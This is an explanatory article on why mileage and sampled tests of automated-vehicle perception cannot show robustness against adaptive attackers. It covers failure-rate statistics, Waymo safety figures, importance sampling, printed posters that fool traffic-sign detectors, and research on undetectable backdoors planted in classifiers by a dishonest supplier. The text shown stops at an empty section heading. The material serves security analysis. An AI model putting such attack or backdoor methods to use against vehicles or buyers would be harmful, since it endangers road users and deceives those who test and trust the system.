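# Why statistical validation of vehicle perception cannot demonstrate robustness against adaptive attackers

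## How is vehicle perception validated statistically, and what does that prove?

Perception is the part of an automated vehicle that turns sensor data, typically camera images, laser range measurements (lidar) and radar, together with map data, into a description of the lanes, signs, traffic lights, road users and other objects around it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a typical design in which the vehicle senses, works out where it is, perceives, predicts how others will move, plans, checks the plan, and then steers or brakes. The vehicle repeats this loop throughout a journey, and the stages after perception depend on the description it produces. If that description omits a stop sign at a junction, for example, the planner may not plan a stop there.

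Statistical validation uses driven miles or sampled tests to estimate how often a perception system describes the vehicle's surroundings incorrectly. The method comes from reliability engineering, where a manufacturer tests a sample of parts and uses the failures to estimate how often the rest will fail.

One trial could be a car's whole approach to a crossroads with a stop sign. The input is then everything the sensors receive on the way, including the sign, the light, the rain on the lens and the lorry parked in front. Perception fails on that input if it has not reported the sign by the last point where the car could brake for it. A detector that misses the sign at 90 metres but finds it at 60 has made an error, but not a relevant one if the car can still brake in time. Perception also fails if it reports a stop sign where there is only a red logo on a billboard, making the car brake hard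 in moving traffic. Engineers call the missed sign a false negative and the imaginary one a false positive.

The test distribution D assigns a probability to every possible input; clear afternoons are common, and signs half covered in snow are rare. The failure set F contains all inputs on which the system under test gives a wrong and relevant output. The failure rate p = P_D(F) is the probability that an input drawn from D lies in F. For long drives, engineers instead use the expected number of failures per mile or hour. F depends on the software and on what the assessor counts as a failure, while D depends on where and when the car drives. Moving the car to a snowier city therefore changes D, and with it p, but not F.

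The validation described so far does not consider anyone who wants the car to fail. To cover that case, security engineers write a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can physically change. At the crossroads, it might describe a person who wants cars to run the stop sign, owns the same model of car to practise on, and can put stickers (the attack artefact) on the sign but cannot touch the victim's vehicle. An adaptive attacker studies the system, including its defences, and chooses inputs to make it fail, within a search budget of trials, computing time or expert hours.

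### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the true failure rate is p per trial and the trials are independent. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n trials in a row all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The assessor therefore decides in advance how much luck to tolerate, a small number α, and makes n large enough that a system with failure rate p would produce a clean run with probability at most α:

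(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

n ≥ −ln(α) / p

At α = 0.05 (95% confidence), −ln(α) is 2.9957, or about 3, so n trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 3/n. To claim fewer than one missed stop sign in a million approaches, a manufacturer needs about three million approaches without a miss.

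Under this rule, the number of trials depends much more on the failure rate to be demonstrated than on the confidence level. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) calculate for perception systems that going from 95% to 99.99% confidence raises the factor only from 3 to 9.21. Demonstrating a rate ten times smaller, however, always takes ten times as many trials. If a failure occurs during the run, the test can still support the claim, but it needs more trials. At 95% confidence, the factor rises to about 4.7 with one failure and about 6.3 with two.

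The 95% confidence level means that a system whose failure rate is p or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system has a failure rate below p. To calculate that probability, an assessor also needs a prior judgement of how good the system was likely to be before the test, and some of the methods below use one.

### Road deaths and the size of today's fleets

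In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to road deaths. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and α = 0.05, the rule requires about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

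That distance would only show a fleet to be no worse than the human average. If the car really had the human death rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or roughly 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without one would show that the fleet's injury rate is no worse than the human average. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply the evidence on deaths and injuries before release, since real vehicles will not have clean records.

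Fleets have grown a great deal since. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It added 50 million in the latest quarter, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. By late October, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was citing more than 300 million autonomous miles, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026), a short item in the Chinese business press. That count may include more than driverless miles.

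Waymo has now driven roughly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, but distance alone does not meet their test. The 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo's published comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic notes that the company has not yet driven enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. At 200 million miles a year, reaching the 8.8 billion miles needed for a reasonably precise estimate would take more than forty more years.

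The statistical case is much stronger for more common outcomes. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, against a human benchmark of 0.21. That is about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo made this comparison itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the research institute of the American car insurers, reached a similar result on a smaller sample. It studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer crashes with injuries, as ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 4% above the human rate, but the sample was small.

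Waymo is also the only operator for which the institute could do the calculation, because others don't have to disclose comparable mileage. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla claimed 10 million robotaxi miles in December 2026 without making clear whether they included supervised driving.

These figures describe whole vehicles. Perception can account for only part of the risk that society accepts from a vehicle, because planning errors and burst tyres contribute too. Testing perception directly also requires someone to label what was really in front of the car. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost of that labelling for Germany. For their best case, they started from one death per 250 million kilometres in 2019, required automated driving to be ten times safer, and allowed perception half of the remaining risk. Labelling one image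 every ten metres would then require 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes per image and the minimum wage, this would cost more than a trillion euros, about a third of Germany's 2019 economic output. They acknowledge that the safety margin and perception's share are guesses, but no plausible guess makes the labelling affordable.

### From an accepted risk to a test target

Where does the tolerated p come from? For failures of perception the relevant standard is ISO 21448, whose subject is the safety of the intended functionality. It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken. A camera with a severed cable has a fault, and an older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults. A camera in perfect order whose software cannot find a stop sign against low sun has what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency. (Deliberate attacks come under separate security standards.)

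In ISO 21448, an acceptance criterion sets how much residual risk counts as reasonable, and a validation target turns that criterion into something a test team can meet or miss, such as a number of hours to drive without a hazardous event. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant, for which an engineer might derive an acceptable rate of one failure per 1,000 hours. By the zero-failure rule, about 3,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence, which is feasible in a field test.

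The tolerable rate can be so high because a driver has both hands on the wheel and will correct a gentle drift out of the lane. Werling and colleagues wrote about BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere. At that level the driver is a poor backup, so the tolerable rate is much lower. ISO 21448 recommends breaking the vehicle-level criterion down into performance figures for components, but Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how. They use the term "approval trap" for the alternative, which is to finish the car first and then drive it until the numbers suffice.

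### Testing sensor channels separately

One way to make a target failure rate easier to meet is to give the vehicle two perception channels that each detect other road users, so that a hazard arises only if both miss. If the channels fail independently, the system's failure rate is the product of their failure rates, and each channel's rate can be as high as the square root of the target.

Testing two independent channels separately reduces the total distance required by a factor of roughly 28,700. Under the mildest assumptions of Gottschalk and colleagues, the tolerated rate is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal perception failures per kilometre, which takes about 15 billion failure-free kilometres to demonstrate directly. With two independent channels, the assessor only has to demonstrate a rate of √(2 × 10⁻¹⁰), or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, for each. Splitting the tolerated probability α of passing by luck between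 the two tests raises the factor from 3.0 to 3.7, so each channel needs about 260,000 kilometres.

Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. A test team records 1,000 pedestrian encounters, in which the camera misses no pedestrians, the lidar misses one and the radar misses two. Combining the three records gives an estimated failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the two-out-of-three rule. A team that tested only the car as a whole, without separate records for each sensor, would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate.

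The saving depends on the two channels failing independently. If the failures of two equally good channels have correlation ρ, both fail together at a rate of about p² + ρp, where p is now the failure rate of one channel. The correlation is harmless only if ρ is no larger than p, which is about one in a hundred thousand in the German example. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers and found correlations close to 0.60 even when the networks differed in training data, architecture and starting weights. With ρ = 0.6, two channels that each meet the relaxed target fail together about 8.5 times in a million kilometres, which is some 40,000 times too often and eliminates the entire saving.

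Those networks classified small pictures of characters and everyday objects, and both networks in a pair used the same kind of image, so the correlation of 0.60 does not measure how a camera and a lidar fail together. Simulated "sensors" that viewed a three-dimensional digit from different sides lowered the correlation, but not enough to achieve the promised saving. Real sensors with different physics may well do better. But heavy snow impairs both cameras and lidar, and a manufacturer would have to demonstrate a correlation of one in a hundred thousand with data in which both channels face the same situations. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis.

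### Making rare events common in simulation

The other way to reduce the miles needed is importance sampling, which simulates rare conditions more often than they occur and gives each failure in them less weight. Suppose low sun is directly behind the stop sign in one approach out of 10,000, and a simulation puts it there in half of its runs. The weight is the condition's true probability divided by its probability in the simulation, here (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 1/5,000. If 1,000 runs include 500 with low sun, and the system misses the sign in 50 of those and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × (1/5,000) / 1,000, or one in 100,000. At that rate, plain sampling would need about 100,000 runs to produce the first miss.

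Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) tested adaptive sampling on automated braking in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error*. Their simulated car follows another at 70 km/h. The car in front stops abruptly, and a crash follows only if the obstacle detector misses it in many successive images. Rendered images look too unlike real ones to test a real detector on, so the researchers replaced the detector with a perception error model, a small network trained to predict how likely the real detector is to find a vehicle, given facts such as distance and occlusion. A second network learned when to make the simulated detector miss more often. It left the probability of detection unchanged while the cars were far apart and lowered it as they came close.

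Ordinary simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. Steered simulation produced 52 in 100 runs, and reweighting them gave an estimated crash probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a standard error nearly as large as the estimate. A cruder scheme, in which the detector missed half the time regardless of the situation, produced 77 crashes in 100 runs. Its estimate was only 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸, because it generated extremely improbable kinds of crashes and hardly any of the likelier ones. An importance-sampling estimate can therefore be wrong by 33 orders of magnitude even when the simulation produces many crashes.

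Even the good estimate has no independent check, because the true value is far too small to measure by plain simulation. It is also only as good as the error model behind it. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that their model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted miss probabilities match the real detector's, and they point out that it ignores weather and time of day and cannot represent false positives. The simulation cannot produce a failure that the error model leaves out, however good the sampling method is.

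### The assumptions behind every such number

Whether the evidence comes from roads, separate channels or simulation, the resulting failure rate depends on four conditions.

Test inputs have to be representative of the use the claim covers. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered an active construction zone, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега. The human benchmarks on Waymo's safety page exclude freeways. This doesn't make the page's figures wrong, but any number of miles on city streets bounds the failure rate only for city streets.

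The trials also have to be independent. Twenty images from one second of driving are nearly identical, so counting them as twenty trials would inflate the evidence twentyfold. Gottschalk and colleagues therefore count one image per one to ten metres. Subtler dependence is a bigger problem. Salako and Muhammad compared the usual calculation with one in which each outcome may depend on the one before, and assumed an assessor who was unsure which was right. As clean trials accumulated, confidence in the system rose at first, then fell, eventually towards zero. This can happen because a very long clean run may mean either that the system is excellent or that conditions were favourable for a long stretch, and an extremely long run can make the second explanation more likely.

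The system also has to stay the same. Every software update changes the situations in which it fails, so strictly speaking the count of miles starts again. Waymo's hundreds of millions of miles come from a succession of software versions. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an enthusiast site's account of the filings, describes two software recalls in November 2026 that covered 4,488 vehicles across two generations of the driving system. One concerned police hand signals, and the company had been sending out the fix since mid-September. Nobody would want Waymo to withhold such a fix to preserve its statistics. Researchers can carry over some confidence from one version to the next, but only with an argument that the change was an improvement, which is itself an assumption.

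Statistical validation also requires the environment to stay the same. Cities repaint lanes, new kinds of scooter appear, and winter arrives in places where the test fleet drove in summer. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods without changes in operating conditions or significant software updates. An attacker can undermine several of these requirements at once.

### How much the records leave out

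Even when all four conditions hold, another difficulty is that logs differ in how much detail they record. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad asked how much it matters if a log shows that a failure occurred but not which kind. Their example is a safety monitor that checks the vehicle's plan and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous plan (a false negative).

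They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, for instance 90% confidence that the monitor fails at most about once in ten billion decisions. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. The conservative method instead calculates confidence using the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's statement. In this example, the assessor wants at least 95% confidence after seeing the record.

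As long as no failure occurs, the same number of clean decisions suffices whether or not the log could have distinguished the two kinds of failure. After a failure, the number depends on whether the assessor considers its kind. Suppose one failure occurs after about 9 × 10¹¹ clean decisions. An assessor who ignores its kind regains 95% confidence after roughly 10¹⁰ more clean decisions. An assessor who takes the kind into account, and who has evidence that neither kind can be rarer than some tiny limit, needs about 10¹³ more, a thousand times as many.

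Without that evidence about each kind of error separately, no amount of error-free operation is enough, because the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor is one that practically never makes, say, false positives. A single false positive then shows that the monitor is not good in this sense, and no number of later successes can change that.

Discarding information about failures can make the system look better. An assessor whose log doesn't separate kinds of failure may choose the most pessimistic prior available and still be too optimistic, because the prior is pessimistic only about the question the log can answer. Salako and Muhammad propose running the calculation for every possible split of the failures into kinds and keeping the lowest confidence. Their numbers are illustrative and have no calibrated link to crashes per mile. They also assume that every failure in the log is labelled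 correctly, which is difficult for a monitor that intervenes, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe whether it needed to. Still, the result suggests that the operator of a fleet with hundreds of millions of miles and a handful of serious events may learn more from recording those events carefully than from driving another ten million miles.

### What a passed test proves

If a perception system is tested on three million independent approaches to stop signs and misses none, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of a miss, P_D(F), is below one in a million. This assumes that the approaches are drawn from the distribution the car will meet in use, that the software and roads do not change, and that the records are accurate. A fleet that makes ten million such approaches a year should then expect fewer than ten missed signs, which is useful for insurers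 and regulators to know.

The claim concerns the total probability that D assigns to the failure set. It does not identify which inputs fail or rule out failures altogether. A system with no failures is certain to pass the test, but one whose failure set has a probability of one in a billion also passes 99.7% of the time, so the result hardly distinguishes the two. A sticker pattern that nobody has ever put on a stop sign has almost no probability under D, so the three million approaches would almost certainly have produced the same result whether or not that pattern makes the system miss the sign.

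## Why does a low failure rate not hold against an attacker who searches?

A failure rate below one in a million means that the failure set F has very little probability under the test distribution D. An attacker with stickers and a ladder can produce a certain set of inputs at a crossroads, the reachable set R, and needs only one that is also in F. P_D(F) does not determine whether such an input exists. Suppose one system fails on a millionth of all approaches, all involving rare combinations of glare and wet asphalt that nobody could stage, while another fails on a billionth, including some with a sticker pattern that any print shop can produce. The second system would be easier to attack despite its lower failure rate.

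Even a crude search can find a failure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker tries ordinary, unmodified inputs until the system fails on one. At a failure rate of one in a million, this takes a million tries on average, which would take just under three hours on rented computers that replay a hundred recorded approaches a second. The tester and the attacker do the same work, but the attacker can stop at the first failure and use it again if somebody can restage it on a road.

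Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much the size of the failure set matters. They expected a classifier that errs on a larger volume of inputs to be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought the volume was irrelevant in most cases and focused on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which uses a network's gradient to calculate one specific change to a given image. The resulting images have a total volume of zero, so random sampling would practically never produce one. Yet most undefended networks misclassify them with very high probability.

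### Two systems that tests cannot tell apart

Suppose system A never misses a stop sign. System B behaves exactly like A except on a set S of approaches, where it misses the sign every time. S might contain the approaches on which the sign carries one particular pattern of stickers, and its probability under D is 10⁻⁹. A tester runs a million independent approaches. The probability that at least one of them falls in S is

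1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

In the other 99.9% of cases, A and B produce identical records, so no statistical method can distinguish them. Any rule for accepting a system must therefore accept B almost as often as A. If A passes with probability 99%, B passes with at least 98.9%. A Bayesian assessor is no better off, because a million clean approaches shift the odds between A and B by a factor of only 0.999, which leaves the assessor's belief about B almost unchanged.

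An attacker who knows S puts the pattern on the sign. A still stops every time, and B fails every time.

A larger test, of three billion approaches, would have about a 95% chance of including at least one from S and so catching this particular B. If S had a probability of 10⁻¹² instead, the same test would have only about a 0.3% chance. For any number of trials a manufacturer can run, there is a set so improbable that the trials would probably miss it, and that low probability does not protect the car from someone who knows what is in the set.

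Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how a dishonest supplier could deliberately build something like B. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier and checks it on a random sample of applications. The check measures accuracy well but misses behaviour on inputs that are rare in the distribution it samples from. The supplier can add a hidden mechanism to any classifier by using a digital signature scheme, cryptography that lets a computer verify who issued a file. Whoever holds the secret key can then change any input very slightly and get a different answer.

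Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This holds for testers who choose their inputs deliberately as well as for those who sample, so the result is stronger than the calculation with A and B. It relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies to testers who can query the classifier but not look inside it. For some simpler kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues hid the mechanism even from a tester who has the complete weights and training data. They also concluded that a classifier could be indistinguishable from a robust one even though every input has an adversarial example (an input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake) close to it.

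A car maker that buys a trained network from a supplier cannot rule out such a mechanism just because the network passes its tests, though none of this is evidence that any vehicle contains one. Whether networks built in good faith resemble B is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from people who searched for failures.

### When the attacker chooses the distribution

The same argument has a more general form. Let Q be the distribution of inputs while an attack is under way, and let M be the largest value of Q(x)/D(x), the factor by which the attack makes an input more common than it was in testing. Adding up over the inputs x in F gives

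P_Q(F) = Σ Q(x) = Σ [Q(x)/D(x)] · D(x) ≤ M · P_D(F)

The failure rate under attack is at most M times the failure rate in testing. For continuous inputs, densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums.

This bound is useful for ordinary changes. If a car moves to a city where snow-covered signs are twenty times as common, and no other input becomes more common by a larger factor, M is 20, so a failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 50,000.

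Suppose that D gives a certain sticker pattern a probability of 10⁻¹², and the attacker puts it on the sign that a car is approaching. M is then at least 10¹², so the bound on the failure rate is at least a million, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To guarantee a failure rate below 1% under this attack, the manufacturer would need a test failure rate below 10⁻¹⁴. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that would take about 300 trillion approaches without a miss.

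If the pattern has zero probability under D, the ratio is infinite. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012), a reference on measures of how distributions differ, includes an example with two outcomes.

Suppose a system fails only on the second of two possible outcomes. It would never fail in tests drawn from a distribution that always produces the first outcome, however long the tests ran, but it would fail half the time under a distribution that makes both outcomes equally likely.

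This bound cannot be improved in general. An identity in *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) equates the largest ratio between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event with the largest ratio between their densities. So for some failure sets, the failure rate rises by a factor of M, or arbitrarily close to it. An assessor who knows only the test failure rate and M cannot rule out those sets.

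A manufacturer could measure Q instead if the attacker had to settle on a procedure before seeing the system. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, such an attacker fixes a distribution, which the defender can sample from and train on. For example, a manufacturer could collect every published sticker attack and measure how often the car fails on them. But an adaptive attacker designs a new pattern after studying the new software, so Q depends on F. If the attacker can choose any input in R, the highest failure rate they can cause is 1 if F and R overlap and 0 if they don't, regardless of the size of the overlap.

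Some attacks do resemble things that happen anyway. Gilmer and colleagues note that knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing a subtle pattern for it, and that signs also blow over in the wind. A car has to cope with missing signs even without an attacker, and a tester can measure how well it does so. An attacker who knocks signs over makes fallen signs more common but does not change how the car handles each one. The test evidence still applies because the tester has already examined the input the attacker uses.

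### One object and every passing car

An attack also removes the independence between trials. Suppose two cars each have a one-in-a-million chance of missing a given sign. If the misses are independent, both cars miss it in one of every trillion pairs of approaches, on average. But if a pattern on the sign causes the misses and both cars run the same software, the second car will almost certainly miss the sign once the first has.

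Dependent failures can occur without an attacker. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a Waymo car hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to the mismatch between the orientations of the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion wrongly. Waymo called the scenario rare. By the time of the recall, which according to Newsday potentially involved 444 vehicles, its cars had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver. The error was in motion prediction rather than perception, but as in an attack, the failures were dependent because the object stayed on the road and the cars that met it ran the same software.

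An attacker can choose an object that stays in place. The operator of the fleet described earlier expects fewer than ten missed stop signs a year. Suppose somebody puts up a pattern that causes a miss nine times in ten, at a junction where a hundred of the fleet's cars pass each day, and nobody removes it for a week. The cars would miss the stop sign there about 630 times that week.

Physical objects can work this reliably. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests of printed posters, 60 centimetres square, that make a sign recogniser detect a sign that is not there. In outdoor recordings at distances of up to 30 metres, in sun, under cloud and at night, the posters succeeded in 83.3% of video frames. The fake stop sign succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sun but only 47.8% at night. Light made little difference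 to a fake 5 km/h speed limit sign, which succeeded in 97.7% of frames in sun, 98.8% under cloud and 96.6% at night. Frames from one recording are far from independent, so these percentages describe a few posters in a few places and are not estimates for posters in general, but an attacker needs only one poster that keeps working.

The researchers designed the posters against one openly available detector, YOLO v5. In a sunny test with the fake stop sign, the attack also succeeded in about 90% of frames on average against six other detectors. So giving the cars in a fleet different software might not make their failures independent again.

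### The distance to the nearest error

The arguments so far apply to any failure set, but they don't establish whether real networks have failures within an attacker's reach. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) approached this geometrically, asking how far a correctly classified image is from the nearest misclassified one, given how often the network fails when random noise is added to the image.

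An image is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 dimensions. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds an independent random amount to every value. In n dimensions, the noisy copy is about σ√n away from the original.

Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, and lies at a distance d from the clean image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. The noisy copy crosses the boundary if this part exceeds d. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the error rate in noise is μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore

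d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

In Ford and colleagues' example, the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error lies 0.23 from the original picture. A typical noisy copy lies 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, away, more than twenty times as far. The noise is spread over 3,072 directions, so hardly any of it points towards the boundary, but an attacker can put the whole change in that direction. If colour values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads a change of length 0.23 evenly over the picture, each value moves by about one step on the usual scale of 256.

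Lowering the error rate helps little against an attacker who searches. The table gives the formula's results for smaller rates, still with σ = 0.1, along with the number of failure-free trials that the zero-failure rule requires at 95% confidence.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest error | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 3 million |
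| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 3 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.70 | 3 trillion |

Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion makes the system ten million times more reliable in noise, but it moves the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.60. Typical noise is at 5.54, about nine times as far away. Moving the nearest error out that far would require an error rate of about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹, which no test could demonstrate.

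### How closely real networks follow the line

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from the formula. They used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified image with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the image step by step in the direction that increases the network's error.

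Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The largest departures came from a network that had adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the network to withstand them. Its errors were farther away than the formula predicts. These distances are the shortest the search could find, so the true nearest error may be closer.

At σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original photograph. The attack found one at 0.189, while the noisy copies were typically about 31 away. An attack that accepted any wrong answer found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. This does not contradict the formula, which predicted only the distance to a poodle error, but it shows that the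 nearest error may not be among those that appear in noise.

The fit is looser for another illustrated image, from CIFAR-10. The attack found an error at 0.159, while the stated prediction was 0.081. The formula gives about 0.11 for the error rate and noise level reported for that image, so the stated prediction does not match the formula.

These experiments test image classifiers against an attacker who can alter every pixel. An attacker with a sticker can alter only part of the scene, but can change that part a great deal, so the distances in the experiments do not translate directly into the size of a sticker.

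### What holds without a flat boundary

A theorem about Gaussian distributions gives a weaker conclusion without assuming that the failure set has a flat boundary. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) states this theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, for a set A with probability Φ(a) under a standard Gaussian distribution. The points within a distance η of A then have a probability of at least Φ(a + η). Among sets with the same probability, those with a flat boundary gain the least from this enlargement, so a failure set of any other shape is within η of at least as much of the distribution.

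Ford and colleagues derive from this that, for any classifier that errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The five networks they examined were already close to this limit, so errors could not be moved much farther from the noisy images without lowering the error rate in noise. Adversarial training increased the distance mainly by lowering that rate.

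But the inequality is about the distance from noisy images, while an attacker usually starts from a clean one. A classifier could fail on every image more than 5.71 away from the clean image and on no others. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, about 1% of noisy copies lie that far out, so the error rate is the same as in the earlier example. The median noisy copy is only about 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. The evidence that errors lie close to clean images comes instead from experiments on particular networks.

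The inequality also requires a Gaussian distribution. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) describes the standard version as very restrictive, and extends it to Gaussian distributions with different spreads in different directions and to other measures of distance. According to *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a group of results uses ordinary test error in this way to show that adversarial examples exist, for high-dimensional problems in which the inputs of each class are similarly concentrated. Nobody has shown that road scenes satisfy such a condition. It does hold for a synthetic dataset cited by Gilmer and colleagues, on which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model whose test error was below 10⁻⁸. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

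### Does this make random testing informative after all?

If errors in noise and errors under attack are correlated, a tester who samples noisy images learns something about attacks. Ford and colleagues draw this conclusion and recommend such tests. They examined several published defences that other researchers had already broken. These defences had seemed to work only because they deprived the attack algorithms of a usable gradient. None of them improved performance in Gaussian noise, so a noise test would have given grounds for suspicion. Such a test also takes little computation, whereas calculating the exact distance to the nearest error is, in general, computationally intractable.

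The objection holds when test results are bad. A network that often fails in mild noise probably makes errors on inputs close to its clean images, so a tester who finds many failures has good reason to reject it.

Good results are much less informative. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 networks on probabilistic robustness, the share of randomly perturbed inputs that a network still handles correctly, and on accuracy under deliberate attack. The figures below are for one network design on CIFAR-10, with random changes of up to 0.03 to each colour value and a standard suite of automated attacks.

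| Training | Correct under random changes | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.64% | 0.0% |
| With random noise | 99.12% | 0.0% |
| With attacks (projected gradient descent) | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the random-change score counts only images that the network originally classified correctly, while the attack score counts all images. Even so, the last two networks differ by only half a percentage point under random changes and by 46 points under attack. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern across their datasets and network designs. Training against attacks also improved robustness to random changes, while training on random changes left robustness to strong attacks near zero.

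The half-space formula makes this less surprising. Random changes of up to 0.03 to each value have a standard deviation of about 0.017. If the boundary were flat, the nearest error would be about 0.05 from the picture at an error rate of one in a thousand, and about 0.10 away at one in a billion. An attacker who may change all 3,072 values by 0.03 can move the picture by up to 1.66. The score under random changes can therefore be close to 100% while the boundary is still well within the attacker's reach.

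A tester could use stronger noise to reveal the difference between the networks. With changes of up to 0.12, the noise-trained network falls to 70.48% and the attack-trained one only to 94.85%. But this test does not establish a score above which a network is safe, because the attack-trained network still failed on more than half of all images under attack.

A network that does worse in noise can also be harder to attack with small changes. Ford and colleagues examined a network that adversarial training had made robust to small changes in images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In Gaussian noise it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, against 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had apparently learned to turn each pixel into black or white, which protects against small changes but not large ones. A tester who ranked the two networks by their accuracy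 in noise would have chosen the one that is easier to attack with small changes.

Sampling is better at revealing weakness than at establishing its absence. A single failure that an attacker could reproduce proves that F and R overlap, but proving that they do not overlap requires a statement about every input in R, which a finite sample from a practically unlimited set does not provide. If the boundary were flat, the error rate would determine the distance to the nearest error, but no sample can confirm that it is flat. A thin spike of failures pointing at the clean image can come arbitrarily close to it while adding less than a billionth to the error rate, and a network with such a spike is another example of system B. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by making the noise part of the classifier.

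A tester can also search for the spike as an attacker would, instead of sampling. A successful attack proves that the spike exists, but as *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out, a failed attack means only that nobody has found an adversarial example yet.

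## What happened when testers searched for failures instead of sampling them?

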